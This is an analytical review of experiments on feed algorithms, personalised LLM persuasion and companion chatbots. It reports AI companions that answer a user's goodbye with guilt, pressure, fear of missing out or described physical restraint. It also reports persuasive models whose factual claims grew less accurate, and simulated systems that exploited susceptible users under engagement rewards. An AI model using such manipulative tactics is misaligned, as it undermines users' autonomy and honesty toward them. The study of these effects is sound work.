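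Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. A platform that asked users whether its summaries swayed them would probably underestimate the summaries' influence.

The summaries mostly changed shoppers' beliefs about the products rather than their preferences. To keep personal taste out of the answers, Wang and colleagues chose products that people can judge before buying and had participants shop for a friend. A shopper who reads that a camera's autofocus is slow still wants a good camera, even if the summary is wrong and keeps her from getting one.

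A second experiment varied the reasons given for the options but not the options themselves. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched preferences they had just stated. A language model wrote an explanation for each option in one of four styles. The first covered only how well the option fitted the person's wishes, and the second added plain facts about sustainability. One of the other two framed those facts persuasively, and the other presented them with a "descriptive social norm", a statement about what other people do.

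The plain facts had almost no effect on people's choices. People made the sustainable choice 69% of the time with framing and 67% with the social norm. The effect appeared for both coffee and hotels, and people were no less satisfied with their choices. Plain disclosure improved people's opinion of the explanations. So in this experiment, as in the one on summaries, people's opinion of a text was a poor guide to how it affected them.

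This is evidence that choices changed, but preferences may not have. Every option already suited the person, so a small influence could have changed which one they picked, and nobody checked whether participants still picked the greener coffee once the explanations were gone. Halimeh and colleagues argue that the method preserves autonomy because it alters only what people read about the options. It does leave the options unchanged, but the facts alone had almost no effect, so the wording must have made the difference. Framing may have helped people notice something they cared about. A social norm may have had the same effect, or it may have made them feel that they ought to conform.

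### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Laboratory experiments last minutes and usually concern things people don't much care about. During the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta and outside academics ran much longer trials on people's real Facebook and Instagram feeds.

In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting users from the normal algorithmic feed to one that put the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The switch did not significantly change how polarised their views on issues were, how hostile they felt towards the other party (known as "affective polarisation"), or how much they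 knew about politics.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the prominence of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Such posts made up 53.7% of what the control group saw, compared with 36.2% for the treated group. Among 23,377 users, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes that the researchers had listed in advance. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another).

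The treated users engaged less with like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw. This could mean that their preference for like-minded content persisted through three months of seeing less of it, though the posts they still saw may have been the most appealing ones.

The null results from these trials are weaker evidence about the algorithm's overall influence than they appear. Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed during the study period, which altered what the control group saw. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that a ranking algorithm also affects what people post, since they learn what it promotes. A user with a chronological feed therefore still reads posts written for the algorithm. The participants were also existing users,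 so any lasting effect of their first months on the platform had already happened.

### A slanted copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies, with 8,883 people, that increased the slant of recommendations, whereas the Facebook trial had reduced it. The researchers built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

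In the first three studies, each person started with one video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video that had just ended and one from the other. The average session lasted about 23 minutes. The researchers measured people's opinions roughly a week before the session and again right after it, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

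Under the slanted system, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced system, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But the slanted system also offered more videos from the person's own side. Liu and colleagues calculate that someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the difference in the videos offered is enough to explain the change.

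In most comparisons, the slant of the recommendations had no detectable effect on opinions. The two exceptions were both in the third study, where people became more conservative by only 0.03 and 0.05 on the scale. The starting video did affect moderates' opinions, so the videos could persuade, but having three agreeable recommendations instead of two apparently changed what people saw too little to affect their opinions. The fourth study removed choice and assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and this did not substantially polarise them either.

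Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months of viewing or on small groups of susceptible people. Small groups matter because, in the chatbot simulations, a model singled out the 2% of users it could exploit. If 2% of viewers moved halfway across the opinion scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.01, which is below the 0.02 to 0.04 that the study could reliably detect.

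### Two trials on X

Researchers have since found ways to run feed experiments without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited X users who installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged any post with at least four of them. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

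The trial took place in summer 2024, before the US presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, some had the flagged posts pushed far down for seven days, while others had extra ones inserted. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the usual rise in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

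The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling. The survey after the trial found no such difference in mood, but the change in feelings about the other party was still there a day later. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. Their use of X did not measurably change, which is some evidence against the idea that platforms must show hostile posts to keep people engaged, although a larger trial might have found a small effect.

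Whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested an ordering they had designed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 users in the United States to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the trial, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

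Turning on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Of the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of President Zelensky of Ukraine. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the two parties didn't change. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

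Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people already using it, those who switched to the chronological feed differed from those who kept the algorithm by 0.02 standard deviations on the index, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people having begun to follow different accounts. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed keeps showing posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm can still affect what people see after they switch it off.

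The researchers also looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain, which comes close to restoring the old screen. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent the trial on the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. It is hard to say how much of this reflects a new preference. People choose whom to follow, but a follow, like an automatic renewal, continues by default. Someone who has lost interest in an activist may keep seeing his posts because she hasn't bothered to unfollow him.

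The trial does not quite show that the effect of turning the algorithm on lasts after it is turned off, because no one had it switched both on and off during the trial. The people who lost the algorithm were already using it before the study, while those who gained it had earlier chosen the chronological feed. Chronological users were somewhat older and better educated, and they used X more often. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. Switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people would be more convincing.

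### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | What changed | How long | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users | Newest posts first | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | About a third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | None detected; 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
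| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube | More one-sided recommendations | About 23 minutes | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when turned on, about none when turned off |

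Longer exposure did not produce larger effects. The two three-month trials found no effect, while a week of reordered posts on X had a measurable one. What the researchers changed probably matters more than how long the change lasted. According to an expert comment on the reordering trial published by Science Media Centre Spain, adjusting how much people see from each political side often does little, whereas removing hostility has a measurable effect. Like-minded sources also post about birthdays and recipes, so many of the posts removed when a third are cut have nothing to do with politics.

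Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on current events but none in party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change. Many of the attitudes measured in the Facebook trials were of the slower kind. The reordering trial changed people's feelings about the other party in a week, which complicates this explanation, but it targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings.

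The Facebook and X results are also fairly close. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook, so a slightly weaker effect there could have gone undetected. An effect that small would change any one person only a little, but it might matter in a close election.

The Facebook trials removed an influence that people had lived with for years, while the clearest effect on X came from adding one. If people keep the accounts they discovered through an algorithm, trials that only switch the algorithm off will tend to find no effect even when it has changed people. The same could apply to the music subscriber, whose playlists and followed artists record choices she made while the software was making recommendations. Those would remain if the firm turned its recommendations off.

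Little is known about how long any of these changes last. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their trial ended, and Gauthier and colleagues surveyed participants who were still using their assigned feeds. There is even less evidence about tastes than about politics. A firm trying to keep its subscribers would want to know whether months of recommendations can make them fonder of its service, but the closest experiment measured how people rated a television programme they had just watched.

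## Experiments on answering objections before they are raised

A persuader who expects an objection can answer it before anyone raises it. For example, a fundraiser who suspects that a householder will say they can't afford to donate might begin by mentioning that most donors give only a pound or two. Psychologists have studied such messages for decades, but mostly by sending everyone the same one. It is less clear whether predicting each person's objection makes the messages more persuasive.

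### Why people resist persuasion

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they become motivated to protect it. He called this reactance. A subscriber who reads "You can't leave now!" may want to leave more than before, even if she has good reasons to stay.

Two other psychologists, Eric Knowles and Jay Linn, distinguished between making an offer more attractive and lowering people's resistance to it. A free month makes a music subscription more attractive, while a promise that subscribers can cancel at any time removes a reason to hesitate. Answering an objection in advance lowers resistance in the same way. Distraction and guilt can also lower it, and some companion chatbots use guilt when a user says goodbye.

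An attempt to persuade someone can fail even if she doesn't resist. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of this research, reserves "motivated resistance" for cases where people don't want to be influenced. An attempt can also fail because its design was poor or because something else got in the way. If a subscriber with a high churn score has stopped listening to music, the firm has no objection to answer.

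### One message with and without the objection

Suppose the firm guesses that a subscriber who listens mostly at weekends thinks £11 a month is too much. It could write to her, "Your plan includes every album in our catalogue, with no adverts." It could also add, "You may feel that £11 a month is a lot for weekend listening." Or it could mention her concern about the price and then answer it: "Two albums every weekend makes about eight a month, which is less than £1.40 each."

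Researchers call the plain version a one-sided message. Mentioning the worry about price makes it two-sided, and answering that worry makes it "refutational". *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a blog post on this research, describes a 1999 review by Daniel O'Keefe that combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Messages that raised and refuted an objection were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive. An earlier meta-analysis had found the same pattern.

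The evidence is weaker for messages like this one, though. O'Keefe found that refutation had an advantage only outside advertising. Advertisements that refuted objections were no more credible or persuasive than one-sided ones, although few studies had compared the two. The average differences between message designs also tend to be small, and the design that works better on average can do worse in a particular case.

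The effect may depend on whether the reader already has the objection. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* describes earlier research in which two-sided corrections worked especially well for people who strongly believed the misinformation, partly because they appreciated having their view acknowledged. That would be a reason to predict who holds an objection, but a wrong prediction could give someone an objection she didn't have. A subscriber who had never thought about the price might work out that she paid £5.50 for each album she played last month, because she played two rather than eight. The retention campaign that increased churn by drawing customers' attention to their usage may have failed in a similar way.

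### Inoculation

The same technique can also protect people from persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire's inoculation theory holds that people are better at resisting an argument against their view if they have already met a weaker version of it, along with a reply. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* identifies threat (the person realises that her view is open to attack) and refutation as the two main components. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* distinguishes passive inoculation, which gives people a counterargument, from active inoculation, which asks them to come up with their own.

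Refuting an argument in advance seems to protect people against other arguments too. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation produced more resistance to persuasion than either supportive messages or no message. Inoculation worked equally well whether the later attack used the arguments people had seen refuted or different ones.

A firm could use inoculation by telling contented subscribers that a rival will offer them a lower price and then explaining what the rival leaves out. This would probably work less well on a subscriber who is about to leave, because inoculation protects a view that a person already holds. A consumer group could instead use it to protect her decision to cancel. Before she presses cancel, the group might warn her that the company will mention the playlists she is about to lose, and then tell her how to export them.

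### Language models that know something about the person

Language models make it easy to write a different argument for each person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, received personal information about the person they were debating.

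When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. If the chance had been 50%, this would raise it to about 65%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the information, and possibly did worse.

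This experiment is less conclusive than it looks, though people often cite it as evidence that personalisation works. Each condition had only 150 debates, and the true increase for personalised GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The increase was statistically significant for personalised GPT-4 but not for the version without personalisation, which doesn't show that personalisation made the difference. Showing that requires comparing the two versions directly.

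Jasper Timm and colleagues got a different result in *Tailored Truths* (2025). Their personalised debating model was less persuasive than both a simple one and written arguments that people just read. The most persuasive version combined personalisation with made-up statistics. Personalisation did badly without the statistics, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the combination.

The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is much more precise. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models had personal information about the participant. In the simplest version, this was the initial rating and the participant's written explanation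 of it. More elaborate versions added facts such as age, education and party.

Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Other changes had more effect:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computation in training, other things equal | about 1.6 to 1.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
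| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The written explanations make this the closest thing to a test of predicted objections on real people. When someone opposed a policy and wrote down why, the model had her objection before the conversation started, without having to guess, yet it gained very little. One likely reason is that the conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model without the explanation could answer her objection once she raised it. Having the explanation only let a model answer sooner. The average effect also includes people who already agreed with the position and had no objection to answer. And the experiment varied what information the model had, rather than whether it answered her reasons before she repeated them.

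One of the eight persuasion strategies, "deep canvassing", takes the opposite approach by drawing out a person's views before giving arguments. Models told to use it were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Waiting to hear the objection therefore didn't help, though this may be partly because a model that spends its first turns asking questions has fewer left for arguing.

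The method that chose replies by predicted persuasion is closer to a system that acts on a predicted refusal. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked the one with the best forecast. This raised a small open-source model from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, matching a much larger commercial one. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too alike for the choice to matter. Predicting people's reactions can therefore help a persuader, but the predictions here used the conversation so far, and adding facts about the individual improved the predictions little.

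### Facts and their accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

The claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Among the combinations that the researchers expected to persuade best, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

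The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. A model asked for many facts quickly may run out of true ones. Even so, the model may still answer a person's objection with a false claim.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

Debaters prepare by working out what the other side will say, so expert persuaders should be good at anticipating objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers, who raise money or support for causes. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking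 to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points | Lead of AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the people who opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. The tool improved their results by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

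Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

I think this helps explain why personalisation adds so little. Someone who can write only 54 words has to guess which objection matters most. A model that writes 294 words can answer several likely objections without information about which one the reader holds. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that more claims may raise the chance that a person meets the argument she is most receptive to. They also suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or that each claim may add a little persuasion. Their data can't separate these explanations.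 They also suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. In that case, some objections would never form, even though nobody had answered them.

To test whether the advantage extended to behaviour, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over a control conversation, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The share of people who gave anything was also 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so the AI turned some refusals into donations, though the sums were small.

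Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. This suggests that many people had not permanently changed what they wanted. But a temporary effect is enough for a fundraiser who needs people to agree today, and a firm that sells a monthly subscription can try again the next month.

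The setting also favoured long arguments. Researchers paid people to take part, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a subscriber who wants to cancel may close the window after the first sentence.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion by models given no such instruction. They used questions from Reddit to simulate conversations between five language models and users who wanted information or advice. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular replies that people had written on Reddit.

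The figure depends on a broad definition. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. Someone who asks for advice usually wants reasons, and a reply that gives reasons can count as a logical appeal. The audit counted techniques, but it couldn't measure whether anyone changed their mind because the users were simulated.

The study is more useful for its findings on how models respond to people. The simulated users had 15 styles, including arguing with the model and correcting it. The models' mix of techniques changed little between styles and depended much more on the topic. For instance, they used much more encouragement in conversations about mental health. This gives no sign that the models had a special way of handling people who were about to disagree. Explicit instructions to persuade changed the models' behaviour more. With those instructions,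 techniques that prompt users to reflect for themselves appeared in only 3.7% of replies, a drop of 17.6 percentage points.

### A model that predicts objections

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) built a persuader that predicts objections, although it argued with other language models rather than with people. Before each message, the persuader lists three objections to its claim. A separate classifier reads the conversation so far and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each one. The persuader receives both and then writes its argument. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the listener's agreement with the claim rises.

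The researchers also trained versions without some of these parts, which shows roughly what each part contributes. The figures below are averages over three sets of topics, for a small persuader arguing with the listener model it had trained on.

| Persuader | Rise in the listener's agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.4 |
| Training only | 14.7 |
| Training and a list of likely objections | 11.9 |
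| Training, the list and estimates of the listener's agreement with each | 19.2 |
| Training, the list and the listener's true agreement with each | 19.4 |

Training with only the general list of objections did worse than training without it. The advantage came from estimating which objections the individual listener held, and these estimates worked almost as well as the listener's actual objections. This is the best evidence that predicting an individual's objection can add something to a general list. The trained persuader also used more "preemptive rebuttal", concessions and appeals to common ground than the untrained one.

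When the listener was a different model, Llama 3.1, the same persuader did slightly worse with the list and estimates than with training alone, so part of what it had learned may be how one particular listener responds. Overall, predicting objections helped in 13 of the 18 combinations of persuader, listener and topic.

People also may not react as the listener models did. Human experts who read 100 of the conversations judged the listener's final opinion correctly 78% of the time. This suggests that the listeners' replies usually matched their reported opinions, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have convinced the experts. People may also notice that someone is answering a thought they haven't expressed. They might find this considerate, or it might provoke reactance, which the listener models were not trained to show.

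*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) applies a similar idea to a person's beliefs and concerns. In one example, an adviser wants a student to quit smoking. If the adviser thinks the student is worried about stress from nicotine withdrawal, they can mention that the programme includes free yoga classes. Tailoring changes which arguments a person receives, so even if it persuades more people than an untailored approach, that would not show that answering a concern before it is raised helps. The yoga classes might have worked just as well after the student had complained about stress.

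### The same answer before and after the objection

None of these experiments gives people the same arguments at different times, before they object or afterwards. To find out whether pre-emption matters, researchers could ask people for their view of a proposal and their main reason against it, and hide that reason from the persuader. Software would predict each person's reason from other information about her. The researchers would then assign people at random to one of four groups:

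1. The persuader makes its case and answers her predicted objection at once.
2. It makes the same case, gives her a turn to reply and then adds the same answer, word for word.
3. It makes the same case and at once answers the objection that is most common among all participants.
4. It makes the same case and answers no objection.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether answering an objection before a participant raises it helps. Comparing the first and third would show whether answering the participant's own predicted objection works better than answering a common one. Everyone in the second group has to get the answer, including people who use their turn to agree. Otherwise only the objectors would get it, and they may be harder to persuade.

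Researchers could use the reasons people wrote at the start to check how often the software guessed correctly, and whether a wrong guess put people off. They should also ask everyone again a month later, without a persuader, in case some people had objections they had not yet raised.

Such a trial might have to be very large. The average effect of personalisation in the 2025 study was 0.43 points. If people's final scores typically differ by 20 points from what their first answers would predict, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. They would need about 1,600 in each group for the same chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

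## Companion chatbots when a user says goodbye or no

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support through conversation. Users can close the app without a word, but some say goodbye first, as they would to a friend. A goodbye is a small refusal because it declines further conversation. The user has voiced this refusal, but it takes effect only when she closes the app, so the chatbot can reply first.

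*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye and how people react to those replies. The app doesn't need to predict anything, because the user has already announced that she is leaving. The findings are therefore about softening or delaying a refusal after it has been voiced.

### How often people say goodbye

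De Freitas and colleagues first searched three sets of conversations for 60 common parting phrases, including abbreviations and misspellings. These phrases appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. They appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

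Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more involved users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That may be right, but they searched every message in each conversation, so longer conversations also had more chances to contain a match.

Most conversations contained no goodbye. To intercept those departures too, a company would have to predict them from other signs, such as shorter replies or longer pauses, and the paper has no evidence that any app does this.

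### An audit of six apps

The researchers then tested the replies of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Only the apps' replies were real, although the researchers call the goodbyes "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, agreed on nearly all of them, and found six manipulative tactics.

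| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | The chatbot describes grabbing the user by the arm |
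| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | The chatbot carries on with the conversation |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, gave none. It was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time, and De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would behave differently. The result fits the idea that apps that earn more from longer conversations discourage people from leaving, though a single exception isn't enough to establish the cause.

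The headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. The other five apps gave 374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes (37.4%), and including Flourish's 200 harmless replies lowers the share to 31%. Some press reports give a higher number. For example, Tangermann writes in *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* that 43% of the interactions used such tactics. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, because the October 2025 version gives 37.4% in its results but still has "nearly half" in its closing discussion. Excluding Chai as well as Flourish would give 43.4%, which may explain the 43% or be a coincidence.

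It is harder to say who is responsible for these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create its characters. A possessive reply might come from a character whose creator made it possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned, and they don't know whether the designers are aware of it. A model trained to prolong conversations could learn the behaviour without anyone asking for it, as the simulated systems did when their reward rose with engagement.

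The audit also doesn't compare the chatbots with people. The most common tactic it found, saying something like "You're leaving already?", is usually polite when a host says it to a guest, though grabbing someone's arm is not.

Since every conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat and lasted only four exchanges, the replies seem to be default behaviour. The audit couldn't show whether an app treats a long-term user differently, for example by learning which appeals work on her.

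### Experiments with a companion called Jessie

Three experiments tested how such replies affect people. The abstract gives the total as 3,300 nationally representative US adults, but the three final samples add up to 3,458, and the paper describes only the second and third as representative.

In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The program then told them their required time was over and had them choose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. The researchers didn't test ignoring the goodbye. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

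The third experiment used the same five messages but no live chat. Instead, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up the app. The last column below comes from that experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
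| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral one. The widely quoted result that they raise engagement "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages people sent after the one about missing out. That number rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of a little over 14 times the original number. People also stayed about six times as long, but that meant 98 seconds instead of 16. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) calls this a 14-fold increase in engagement, which sounds like much more than three or four extra messages.

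The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me". A company that counts messages would record this as engagement, although the user has now said no twice. In 43% of the conversations, people replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Even after the message about grabbing their arm, 43.5% were polite.

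Part of the effect may come from ordinary turn-taking. When a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell the user, it invites the user to ask what it is, while "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation. Users showed curiosity in all the conversations the researchers read from the group that received the "one more thing" message. Comparing that message with a harmless question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, would help separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of any reply that calls for an answer.

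The program prompted every participant to say goodbye after a paid session, so the decision wasn't their own. A user who has a train to catch might close the app whatever it replied, while one who talks to a companion every night might find it harder to leave than these participants did.

### Curiosity and anger

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt just after the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the message about missing out. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues connect this anger with reactance and suggest that angry users stay briefly to protest or correct the chatbot. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the results.

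The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people rated only after the conversation ended. Staying for several more minutes might lead someone to remember having been curious.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the claim about curiosity. It compared only the neutral reply and the message about missing out, after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Curiosity was about 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale after the message about missing out, while enjoyment hardly differed. The message again kept people in the chat longer, and it worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the tactic doesn't need a deep relationship, but acknowledge that much longer or more intimate conversations might strengthen tactics that rely on guilt.

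### What the company risks

In the third experiment, people rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral one. Messages that used restraint or emotional neglect raised their intention to quit the app by more than 20 points, and messages that pressured them to respond raised it by about 15. But the messages about missing out and leaving too soon made no significant difference. People's intention to criticise the app to others followed the same pattern.

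The message that kept people longest produced no measurable rise in their intention to quit. A company that judges harm by cancellations and complaints therefore has an incentive to keep using it, and would probably drop only the cruder messages. However, the ratings came from people who had read a single exchange, and "one more thing" may become more irritating with repetition.

Recognising the tactic may help people protect themselves. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. This could also explain why subtle messages work better than needy ones.

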